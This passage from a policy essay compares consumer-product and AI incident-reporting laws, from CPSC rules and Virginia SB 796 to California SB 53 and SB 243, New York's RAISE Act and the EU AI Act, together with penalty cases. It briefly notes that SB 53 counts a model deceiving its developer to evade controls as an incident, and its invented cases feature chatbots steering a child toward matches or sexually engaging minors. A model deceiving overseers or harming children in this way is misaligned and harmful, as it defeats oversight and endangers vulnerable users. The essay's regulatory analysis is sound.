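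The agency also treats a company as knowing something once any employee able to grasp its importance has received it, a principle called imputed knowledge. It allows at most five working days for the news to reach the executive responsible for reports. A company also counts as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care, even if nobody read them. If a father sends a toymaker's help desk a vague email about a toy that burned his daughter's hand, the company could take about 16 working days, a little over three weeks, to report it. If the email plainly described a dangerous fault, the company would not get the ten days for investigation.

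The first report can be short. It identifies the product and its maker, describes the hazard and any injuries, and names the person reporting. A fuller report follows, with model and serial numbers, the number of units sold, copies of complaints and a chronology that starts with the first warning the company received. A shop can meet its duty by writing to the manufacturer and sending the agency a copy. A company need not report if it actually knows that someone else has adequately informed the agency.

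A company can report an incident without admitting that its product is defective, and it may deny a defect in the report itself. Otherwise, lawyers would have a strong reason to tell the company to wait, because the cause is often unknown when an investigation starts. CPSC staff advise companies to report when in doubt, and companies that report late risk civil and criminal penalties.

### Choking incidents and repeated lawsuits

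Companies have a separate duty to report incidents in which a child chokes on a marble, small ball, latex balloon or other small part from a toy or game, and then dies, suffers a serious injury, stops breathing for any length of time or gets treatment from a medical professional. This rule is much easier to apply than section 15(b) because the company only has to recognise the event, not decide whether the toy was defective.

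Section 37 of the act requires a manufacturer or importer to report when three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model have ended in a settlement or a court ruling for the injured side within a set two-year period. The report is due within 30 days after the third. Because a lawsuit can take years, the agency expects to have heard about the hazard under section 15(b) long before. If the law treated Character.AI as a consumer product, the settlement with Megan Garcia would be the kind that counts towards the three.

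### Virginia's SB 796

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) would have created an incident-reporting duty specific to chatbots. The version that went to a final vote in the Senate contains no duty of loyalty to users, although Bernstein describes the bill as imposing one. The bill's reporting rules cover users of any age, even though its title is the Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Minors Act. Covering all ages is sensible because an operator often doesn't know how old a user is.

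An operator would have had to report when a user suffered one of five "covered harms" arising from interactions with a chatbot: death, a suicide attempt, self-harm needing medical attention, a psychiatric emergency leading to urgent treatment, or a serious physical injury needing medical attention. The operator would have had to send the report to the state's attorney general within 15 days of learning of the incident. The report would have included the date of the incident, the date the operator learned of it, a short description with the reasons for connecting it to the chatbot, and any action the operator had taken. The operator could have sent corrections within 60 days of the first report.

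This is a good list of harms, especially because it includes psychiatric emergencies, which fit poorly into product law. The list of what a report must contain is weaker. It omits the model version, the hidden instructions in use and the user's age, although section 15(b) requires model numbers and date codes even for simple products such as toasters. An investigator with 40 such reports would struggle to tell whether the incidents all followed the same update.

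The bill handled immediate danger separately. An operator that learned a user faced an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury would have had 24 hours to make reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or the police. If it didn't have enough information to send help, it would have had to urge the user to call emergency services, encourage them to find a trusted adult, and record why it couldn't notify anyone. The bill would generally have protected operators from lawsuits over notices they gave in good faith.

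This is a rescue duty more than a reporting duty, and it is harder to get right. A full day is a long time for someone in immediate danger, but a mistaken alert could bring police to the home of a teenager who was writing song lyrics, and teenagers who hear of such visits may stop confiding in anyone. The incident report to the attorney general carries much less of this risk, so a legislature could adopt it without the rescue duty.

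The bill would have kept incident reports confidential, though the attorney general could have published statistics that identified no users and revealed no trade secrets. The federal rules state that a report is not an admission, but the bill did not. It would have required an operator to explain in writing why it believed its chatbot was connected to a death, while also giving families a right to sue. Confidentiality would have reduced the risk of families using that explanation in a lawsuit, but a cautious lawyer would still have advised the operator to find no connection.

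The duty applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide across all their own and their affiliates' chatbots. Customer service bots and tools not offered to the general public were exempt. The threshold would have covered the well-known services but left out a companion app with 400,000 users, even though the bill's short form would hardly have burdened a small company.

### Why Virginia shelved the bill

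The Virginia Senate passed the bill on February 17, 2026 with 36 votes in favour, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026). A House committee then considered a new draft that would have kept the reporting duties and let the attorney general demand company records. But on March 2 the committee postponed the bill to the next session by voice vote, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026).

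The main reason seems to have been money. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Virginia stood to lose more than $800 million, Cardinal News (2026) reported. The committee's chairman, Democrat Cliff Hayes, set three conditions for AI bills: they could not conflict with the state's data protection law, they could not put the broadband money at risk, and the budget had to cover any cost to taxpayers. Most of Virginia's AI bills that year were dropped or delayed until 2027, according to VPM News (2026).

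Legislators disagreed about whether the danger was real. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored a related chatbot bill in the House, blamed the order's chilling effect. Senator Saddam Salim, whose own AI bill the committee had also postponed, called the order a "smoke screen" for excessive caution and doubted that Virginia would have lost the funds. The order gave child-safety laws special treatment, but this evidently did not reassure the committee. The committee recommended further study rather than voting the bill down on its merits, so the bill could return in 2027.

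### What the enacted AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, requires operators to send a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting July 1, 2027. Operators must already show a notice about crisis services, such as a suicide hotline, to users who express suicidal thoughts (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The report must give the number of these notices in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, and it may include nothing else. The office then posts the data online, according to *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

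A count of notices is hard to interpret. If one app shows 50,000 notices and another shows 5,000, the first might have more distressed users, more users in total, or better software for detecting distress. An earlier draft of the law would have been more useful. According to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature considered requiring regular outside audits and having operators count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The count of chatbot mentions would have measured the product's behaviour instead of the user's. The final law includes neither the counts nor the audits.

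California's other AI reporting law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act were written for disasters. Both apply to developers of "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
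- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

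The enacted text gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, although a California State Assembly committee analysis describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. The two dates could be months apart if nobody at the company notices the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

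New York uses the same definition of an incident but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Imminent danger again shortens this to 24 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

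In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so Article 73 probably applies to few or no systems yet. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which could cover a model behind an assistant that children use.

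| Rule and status | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 15(b), in force | A broken safety rule, a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers to the CPSC | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation if the facts are unclear |
| US choking rule, in force | A child chokes on a small part, ball, marble or balloon, with serious consequences | The same companies to the CPSC | 24 hours |
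| US section 37, in force | Three resolved lawsuits over death or grievous injury from one model in a two-year period | Makers and importers to the CPSC | 30 days after the third |
| Virginia SB 796, shelved | Death, attempted suicide, or serious self-harm, psychiatric emergency or injury arising from a chatbot | Operators with 500,000 monthly users to the attorney general | 15 days from knowledge |
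| Virginia SB 796, shelved | A user in imminent danger | The same operators to emergency services or police | 24 hours |
| California SB 243, reports from 2027 | No event needed: a count of crisis notices | Operators of companion chatbots to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year |
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
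| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, effectively delayed | Serious incident | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases |

### Three invented cases

A sixteen-year-old dies by suicide after seven months of nightly conversations with a companion app that has two million users. Her parents find the conversations and send them to the company. If SB 796 were law, the company would have to report her death to the attorney general within 15 days of learning of it, provided the company accepted that the death arose from the conversations. The bill's 24-hour duty might have applied earlier, if the company knew she was in immediate danger.

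Under SB 243, the company would count only the crisis notices she saw. A notice she saw in January 2027 would first be reported in 2028, as part of the total for 2027. A single death of this kind would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Article 73 doesn't apply because companion apps are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Section 15(b) would require a report within days, but only if a court accepted that an app is a consumer product. None of the American laws in the table that are now in force clearly requires the company to report her death to any authority.

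In the second case, a five-year-old asks her talking bear about birthday candles, and it tells her where families usually keep their matches. Her father overhears, moves the matches and emails the toymaker, and nobody is hurt. Section 15(b) probably applies, because the bear is a consumer product and a toy that leads small children to matches could cause a serious burn. The toymaker might investigate for up to ten working days to see whether the bear gives similar answers to other children. It would be unwise to dismiss the answer as a fluke of random word choice, because under the agency's regulations even one defective product can be a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious.

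None of the AI laws requires a report about the bear. SB 796 requires one only if there is an injury, and the toymaker may have far fewer than 500,000 users. The incident would not count under SB 243 because the bear issued no crisis notice. Article 73 does not cover incidents that a parent stops before they lead to harm.

In the third case, an operator changes its filters on a Friday evening. The change accidentally switches off the age settings, and over two days the chatbot engages 10,000 minors in sexual role-play. An engineer notices on Sunday and restores the old filters. No child is known to have needed medical care.

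No rule in the table clearly requires a report. Section 15(b) would apply only if it covered both the app and a harm that is neither an injury nor, in most cases, an illness. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover the event, and Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. SB 796 would require a report only if a child later suffered one of its five harms. The bill defines "explicit content", but none of its duties uses the term. The company could fix the fault on Sunday and tell nobody, even though this is the largest of the three events and the easiest to document.

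### Actual harm or near miss

Limiting reports to actual harm keeps their number down and gives companies a fairly clear test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommends starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms and expanding it after reviewing the first reports. They warn that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes defined incidents too broadly and collected more noise than useful information. Governor Newsom requested the report and the state legislature cited it in SB 53, but its focus is the most advanced models, not chatbots for children.

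The advice still fits them reasonably well. A popular assistant produces so many replies that a duty to report every one that "could" hurt a child would overwhelm the regulator. But under an injury-only rule, neither the bear nor the two-day fault would have to be reported. The regulator would learn about a hazard only after it had hurt someone, which section 15(b) exists largely to prevent.

It would be better to list a few near misses that are serious and easy to recognise, such as sexual conversation with a user the operator knows or has good reason to believe is a minor, encouragement of self-harm, and instructions that lead a young child to something dangerous. An operator could report isolated cases in batches and send an urgent report when one fault affects, say, more than 100 children. That number is arbitrary, but a regulator could change it after a year of reports, in line with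 what Bommasani and Singer's group suggest.

They raise the possibility of exempting developers from some mandatory reports if those developers test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would suit children's products badly, because a test before release can't show how a lonely thirteen-year-old will respond to a character after four months, or what a later update will do. Good testing is worth rewarding, but the reward shouldn't reduce the information collected about injuries.

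### When a company counts as knowing

Most of these deadlines start when the company knows something, and the laws differ on what counts as knowing. SB 796 uses "obtaining knowledge" and SB 53 uses "discovering", and neither defines its term. The RAISE Act also counts a reasonable belief. Section 15(b) is the broadest, because it also covers what the company would have learned with due care.

The difference is large for a chatbot because the operator may hold the evidence before anyone complains. If its software labels a conversation "high risk of suicide" and no employee reads it, the reporting deadline may never start to run under a strict reading of "knowledge". That gives the operator a reason to review conversations less closely, because closer review will give it more to report.

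In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how often duties like these apply when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases outside the study's scope, which left 480. They then used a program to search the incident reports and accompanying data for signs that companies had done what nine provisions in three governance frameworks require. For Article 73, for example, the program checked the incident's severity and whether there was evidence of formal reporting.

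The program found no sign of such a report in 82.9% of the incidents that the researchers thought Article 73 covered. It found no evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act requires in 77.1% of all 480 incidents. Companies' monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

These numbers do not show that companies broke the law in four out of five cases. The sample wasn't limited to Europe, and Article 73 did not yet apply for nearly all of the period. Reports to regulators are often confidential, so a search of public accounts would miss them. The researchers distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding of non-compliance and suggest checking the automated coding against expert judgement in future work.

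Their most striking comparison is weaker than it looks. Of the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% at least partly met the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But the program's test for monitoring included how an incident was detected, so incidents that companies found themselves were bound to score better. The 5% figure is also probably too low for AI failures in general, because problems that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely enter a public database.

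The study does support the claim that the public usually hears about AI failures from someone other than the company. A rule that depends on what the company happens to notice would therefore be unreliable. The due-care standard in section 15(b) is a better model, and a legislature could adapt it by treating an operator as knowing about an alert from its own safety software after a fixed time, such as two working days. Operators would object that these alerts are often false. Requiring a trained person to review the most serious ones would answer much of that objection without sending every false alarm to the state.

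### Single events and patterns

A cracked toy can be enough to reveal a defect, but one bad reply from a chatbot is weaker evidence because replies vary at random. This is a reason to count events over time, as SB 243 requires. However, its yearly total leaves out the details of individual events, so a regulator who saw the number double could not tell when the rise began or which version of the chatbot was running.

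Deaths and serious self-harm need individual reports because they are rare enough to examine one by one. It is hard to decide which of them are connected to a chatbot. Most American teenagers use ChatGPT, so many who attempt suicide will have used it only for homework. A law that covered every user who died would mostly collect reports of unrelated deaths. But the phrase "arising from" in SB 796 leaves the company to decide whether there was a connection, which is what the regulator most needs to investigate.

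The choking rule suggests a way around this, since it requires companies to report observable facts before the cause is established. A similar rule for chatbots could require a company to report when a user died or was treated after self-harm, if the user had discussed suicide or self-harm with the chatbot in the previous 90 days. The company would not be admitting that its product played any part. Some reports would concern chatbots that had responded well, and those would be useful for comparison.

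Staged reports would also make it easier to balance speed and accuracy. The CPSC already accepts a brief first notice followed by a full account, and SB 796 allowed 60 days for corrections. For chatbots, the first notice should come within days because the version involved may soon be unavailable. It could be limited to the date, the harm, the version and confirmation that the company has saved the conversation.

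### The model's developer or the app's operator

SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on the developer that trained the model, while SB 796 and SB 243 place theirs on the operator. For injuries to children, the operator is usually the better choice because it has the account, receives the parents' complaint and wrote the hidden instructions. The developer of an open-weight model may never see a conversation from the apps that use it.

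But an operator hears only about its own users. Suppose a developer updates a model that 30 companion apps rent, and each app then has one unusual case of self-harm. No operator would have much reason to suspect the model, but a developer that heard from all 30 would notice quickly. Bommasani and Singer's group propose mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for downstream users. If companion app operators counted as such users, reporting would be optional for the company most likely to hear about the injury.

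Section 15(b) avoids the choice by putting the duty on every company in the chain and excusing those that know the agency has already been adequately informed. Its arrangement for shops would work well here, with one change. An operator could send its report to the regulator and a copy, with the child's name removed, to the model's supplier. The supplier would have to add what the operator may not know, such as which version of the model was running that day and whether other customers had reported the same thing.

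## Penalties for companies that do not report

A company that reports late under section 15(b) risks a civil penalty, a fine that requires no criminal conviction. An executive who deliberately hides a hazard can go to prison, though this is very rare.

### How the CPSC sets a fine

The CPSC can collect at most $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. These amounts, from the CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021), took effect in January 2022. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the agency to adjust them for inflation every five years. New amounts were therefore due by December 1, 2026, for violations after January 1, 2027, and the new cap for a related series will probably be a little over $20 million.

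Each unsafe product counts as a separate violation, so a company reaches the cap with 143 units. Almost any mass-market toy sells more than that, so in practice the cap sets the maximum penalty. A company pays more than the cap only if it has committed more than one series of violations.

The agency must consider how serious the defect was, whether anyone was hurt, how many defective products the company distributed and how large the company is, with some leniency for small businesses. In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive About Failure to Report* quotes the full list. The violation must be "knowing", in the same broad sense as for the reporting duty.

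For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also show that the company acted willfully (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An individual faces up to five years in prison for each offence. A company's criminal fine can reach twice what it gained or twice what its victims lost, so it can exceed the civil cap.

### Peloton's treadmill

In December 2018 Peloton began receiving reports of injuries on its Tread+ treadmill, which could pull people, pets and objects under its rear end. A child died in early 2021, according to Front Office Sports' *Peloton Fined $19M For Failing to Immediately Report Defects*. Peloton notified the CPSC that March, more than two years after the first reports. By then it had received more than 150 reports, including the death and 13 injuries such as broken bones and friction burns (Insurance Journal, 2023).

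In April 2021 the agency publicly warned families with small children to stop using the machine. Peloton at first called the warning misleading, then recalled about 125,000 treadmills on May 5. Some recalled machines went out to customers afterwards.

On January 5, 2023, the CPSC announced that Peloton would pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000 (CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023)). Of this, $16,025,000 was for late reporting, the maximum under the older cap that applied. The remaining amount, about $3 million, was for distributing recalled treadmills. The total was less than half a percent of Peloton's revenue of about $4 billion in the fiscal year of the recall.

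Peloton's shares fell about 15% on the day of the recall, but were down 4% in early trading on the day of the penalty. Companies may therefore fear bad publicity more than they fear the CPSC. But that fear doesn't clearly encourage reporting, because a report often leads to the recall and the publicity.

### Gree's dehumidifiers

Charley Loh, chief executive of Gree USA, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer, were both part owners of the company. In September 2012 they received several reports that the company's Chinese-made dehumidifiers could catch fire, but they kept selling them for at least six months before telling the CPSC, according to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*. The machines were linked to more than 450 fires.

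The Gree companies agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. Prosecutors obtained an indictment against two executives on March 28, 2019 (Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025)). In 2021 the companies agreed to pay $91 million to resolve criminal charges, almost six times the civil penalty.

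In November 2023 a jury found two executives, Chu and Loh, guilty of conspiring to defraud the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and of failing to report defective dehumidifiers. They were the first executives convicted of failure to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act. On June 16, 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh to 40 months and a $12,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*. Prosecutors had asked for as much as ten years each, and the defence had asked for probation. The judge refused both requests and said the men had put their own finances above consumers' safety (Courthouse News). Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

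Companies cannot treat prison as a cost of doing business, but the prison terms in this case came almost 13 years after the first reports and depended on proof of what two people knew. At a large AI company, a warning about a chatbot might pass through a safety team, a product team and several managers, and prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that any one person willfully hid it.

A third case shows that a company that closes may pay little of a large announced fine, and the operator of a small companion app could close just as easily. Royal Sovereign, an importer of air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and one death, told the CPSC in 2010 that it knew of two fires when it knew of at least 16. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences for Defective Product* (2026) puts the company's total exposure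 at more than $24 million, including an $8 million criminal fine imposed in April 2026. But the company had already closed, and Morrison Foerster reports that the government suspended all but $100,000 of the $16 million civil part.

### Nursery products and recent enforcement

In the best-known case over nursery products, Graco Children's Products agreed in March 2005 to pay a much smaller penalty, $4 million, for failing to report hazards promptly in infant carriers, high chairs and other goods. The case covered about 12 million products, so the fine was roughly 33 cents per product. *Jailed or Fined for Breaking CPSC Rules* lists a $2.3 million penalty that Mattel and Fisher-Price agreed to pay in June 2009, but it was for breaking a ban on lead paint in toys, not for reporting late. Congress had already voted to raise the cap on penalties to $15 million, but the increase did not take effect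 until August 2009.

The CPSC now collects few penalties, but they are large. Fiscal year 2025 brought just two settlements, as Gilbert (2026), in *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle CPSC*, notes. There were at least four in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September:

- Clorox, $14.15 million in January, over bacteria in a cleaning product;
- Shimano, $11.5 million in March, over bicycle cranks that could break;
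- Daikin, $8.5 million in June, over air conditioners that could catch fire;
- Johnson Health Tech, $16.875 million in August, over treadmills that changed speed by themselves.

CPSC's *Newsroom Press Releases* lists no further penalty between late September and November 25. The four penalties in 2026 total about $51 million, close to the $52.4 million that former chairman Alexander Hoehn-Saric reported for a 12-month period (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.5 Million Penalty for Product Safety Violations*). Five settlements in fiscal year 2014 totaled only $7.5 million. None of the four 2026 penalties involved a product made for children.

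The Johnson case is some evidence that fines alone don't deter late reporting. The company had already paid two penalties for similar failures, including $3 million in 2015 (Product Safety Letter, *CPSC FY2015 Civil Penalty Average Rises to $2.3 Million*, 2015). Between March 2018 and October 2022, it received at least 874 reports of the new fault, including 71 of injuries, but did not promptly notify CPSC. In 2021 it twice changed how it made the treadmills, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Shimano allegedly made nine rounds of changes to its cranks before it reported the problem.

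The CPSC treats quiet fixes like these as a sign that a company knew about the hazard. Chatbot operators change their products all the time, and many of the changes fix safety problems. Operators might hesitate to make these fixes if every one counted as proof of a hidden defect, but if none counted, they could repair serious faults without telling anyone, as Johnson did.

### Would the fines deter an AI company?

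The $17.15 million cap equals about 45 minutes of revenue for Meta, which took in about $200 billion in 2025, and about half a day of revenue for OpenAI, which took in about $13 billion that year. For a companion app with annual revenue of $30 million, the same fine would take more than half of a year's revenue.

A company that cared only about money would also multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost of the maximum fine is about $1.7 million. Counting only the fine, the company gains by not reporting whenever that saves more than the expected cost. The true chance is unknown because nobody can count the reports that companies never make. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the cost of being caught, and for the largest companies the fine is a very small part of the calculation.

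Five Democratic senators want to remove the cap on a series of violations and raise the limit for a single violation to $250,000. Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026) argues that the current cap is too low for multi-billion-dollar companies, which seems right. But the bill would leave the agency with enormous discretion. If each product counted as one violation, a case involving 125,000 treadmills could in theory bring a fine of $31 billion. For an app with two million users, it is unclear whether a court would count one product or two million.

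State legislation on chatbots differs in how it calculates penalties. Virginia's shelved SB 796 would have allowed up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law, allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and its main duties begin in July 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires safeguards such as crisis protocols, time limits and reasonable measures to prevent sexual content.

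Suppose a faulty filter exposes 100,000 children to sexual role-play over 30 days, and all of them live in the state whose law applies.

| Law | Maximum rate | Exposure for 100,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, if it covered the app | $17.15 million per related series | $17.15 million, or about $172 per child |
| Virginia SB 796, shelved | $50,000 per violation per day | $1.5 million for one breach lasting 30 days |
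| California SB 1119, negligent | $5,000 per affected child | $500 million |
| California SB 1119, intentional | $15,000 per affected child | $1.5 billion |

The Virginia figure is low because penalties under the bill depend on the number of requirements broken and the number of days, rather than the number of children affected. If 20 of the children later suffered a harm that the operator had to report, and it was 30 days late with all 20 reports, the penalty could reach $30 million. That assumes a court would treat each missing report as a separate violation, which the bill doesn't settle. The California figures are also maximums, and they would be lower for a fault that affected children across the country. About 12% of American children live in California, so a prosecutor there could seek roughly $60 million for negligence or $180 million for an intentional violation.

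California's SB 1119 has a better penalty for unsafe products than Virginia's SB 796 had. Even $60 million is several times the federal cap, so SB 1119 should make operators take its safeguards seriously. But it does much less to make them report, because it doesn't require them to report injuries to the state. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. If it deliberately deleted a dead girl's conversations, the penalty for that violation might be only $15,000, because she would be the only child affected. SB 796 had a better penalty for not reporting. Hiding her death for a year past the deadline could have cost the operator $18.25 million.

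### The incentive not to look

Large penalties can make a company avoid learning about harm. For example, a companion app in California might have a fault that would affect 100,000 children over a year. If the operator doesn't look for it, there might be a 5% chance that an outsider finds it and a prosecutor wins the full $500 million penalty for negligence. The expected cost is then $25 million.

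If the operator monitors conversations, it might find the fault after a month, when about 8,000 children have been affected. If it then fixes the fault and tells the state, and a prosecutor again wins the full penalty, it pays $40 million even though it protected the other 92,000 children. Not monitoring would be cheaper unless the chance of discovery rose above 8%. Monitoring also creates a legal risk, because an operator that knows about a fault and is slow to fix it could face the higher penalty for an intentional violation.

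The numbers are invented, and a sensible prosecutor would go easier on a company that came forward. But an operator can't rely on leniency unless the law guarantees it. The problem is worse for chatbots than for treadmills because many harmful conversations stay unnoticed in an operator's records until someone searches for them, whereas Peloton's customers sent in their complaints without being asked.

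Private lawsuits add to the incentive to report, because a family's lawyers can demand the company's internal studies and alerts. California's SB 243 lets an injured user claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (California Legislature's *SB 243*). SB 1119 lets children and parents claim for actual harm. An earlier draft also allowed punitive damages (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*, 2026), but the final law does not.

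School districts suing Meta allege that the company ended a study in 2020 after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. Whoever is right, the lawyers who advise AI companies have probably noticed that research on harm can be cited against a company in a lawsuit.

Families should keep their right to sue. Much of the evidence about companion apps has become public through lawsuits, and attorneys general don't have the staff to replace those suits.

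### Getting companies to look and report

**Protection for prompt reporters** would change companies' incentives most directly. If the operator in the example paid a tenth of the normal penalty for a fault it found, fixed and reported within days, its cost would fall from $40 million to $4 million, and looking for faults would be the cheaper choice. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. But a company might release a careless product and rely on reporting its faults to reduce the penalty. The discount should therefore exclude repeat offenders, deliberate violations and incomplete reports like Royal Sovereign's, and it should reduce only the state's penalty, not a family's compensation.

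**A duty to monitor** makes failing to look for harm a violation, so companies no longer benefit from not knowing about it. SB 796 would have required systems to detect suicidal users and growing emotional dependence, and SB 243 already requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. The main objection is privacy, since some teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought employees were reading their messages. A vague duty could also lead to software that monitors everything but rarely raises an alert. The duty needs to specify which harms to look for and how quickly someone must review them.

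**Whistleblower protection** helps when staff know about a hazard and managers do not report it. The Consumer Product Safety Act protects employees who report violations, but SB 1119 has no equivalent. Adding one would cost little and would raise the chance of discovery, which in the example matters as much as the size of the fine. An employee might disclose children's private conversations along with the evidence, so the law should direct such reports to a regulator. Protection would not help at a company where nobody has looked for hazards, because employees would have nothing to disclose.

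**Independent audits** work even if no employee comes forward. SB 1119 requires operators to get their first audit by January 2029, or before launch for later products, and another every two years. The lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which leaves out most dedicated companion apps. Startups had complained about the cost, which is a fair concern, but the exemption is long for products that may be among the riskiest. The operator also chooses and pays the auditor, who mainly checks policies and controls rather than searching for injured children.

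The CPSC has begun to supervise companies more closely after they fail to report. Johnson must appoint a permanent product-safety official, carry out yearly internal audits and send the agency sworn reports for three years. Feldman argues in the *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) that such measures are needed where fines don't correct the underlying failures. This makes sense for a company on its third penalty, but for a chatbot that millions of children use, it would be better to have the safety official and yearly audits in place before the first penalty.

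## Collecting reports from families, hospitals and the press

Because companies may overlook or hide problems, the CPSC supplements their reports with injury records from hospitals and complaints from the public. Most of what is known about harm to children from AI products has come from journalists and lawsuits.

### From 70 emergency rooms to a national estimate

The hospital data come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which dates from 1972 and covers roughly 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments. According to CPSC's *NEISS Overview Fact Sheet* (2026), these hospitals report every emergency visit that involves a consumer product, plus every poisoning of a child under five, and the agency estimates the national total from their cases.

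*Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026) describes how NEISS collects injury data each day. Emergency staff write up each visit as usual, and a NEISS coordinator then reads all of that day's records and codes the relevant ones. The codes are detailed enough to distinguish a walk-behind lawn mower from a riding one. The coordinator also adds the patient's age and a short account of the accident. CPSC investigators follow up with the patient or family in fewer than 1% of cases.

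Each case in the sample represents many others across the country. If every sampled hospital counted equally, each would represent about 71 hospitals, and 30 injuries from one type of toy would become a national estimate of about 2,100. The real weights vary and are much lower for children's hospitals because the CPSC samples a larger share of those. The agency generally treats an estimate as unreliable if it rests on fewer than 20 cases or comes to fewer than 1,200 injuries.

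NEISS therefore works well for common hazards, such as trampolines, and poorly for rare ones. The public data also list the type of product but not the brand. A baby who dies at home may never reach an emergency room, so the agency also collects death certificates and coroners' reports.

### Public complaints and section 6(b)

In 2011 the CPSC opened SaferProducts.gov, a public database of product reports that include brand names. Anyone who files a report must describe the product and the harm, name the maker, give contact details and confirm that the account is true. The agency normally sends the report to the maker within five working days, and withholds the name of the person who filed it unless that person agrees to share it. It publishes the report ten working days later, with the maker's comment if there is one. If the maker claims a serious inaccuracy, the agency can delay publication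 by another five working days while staff check. A complaint can therefore become public about three weeks after a family files it, even if the CPSC has not reached a view on the product.

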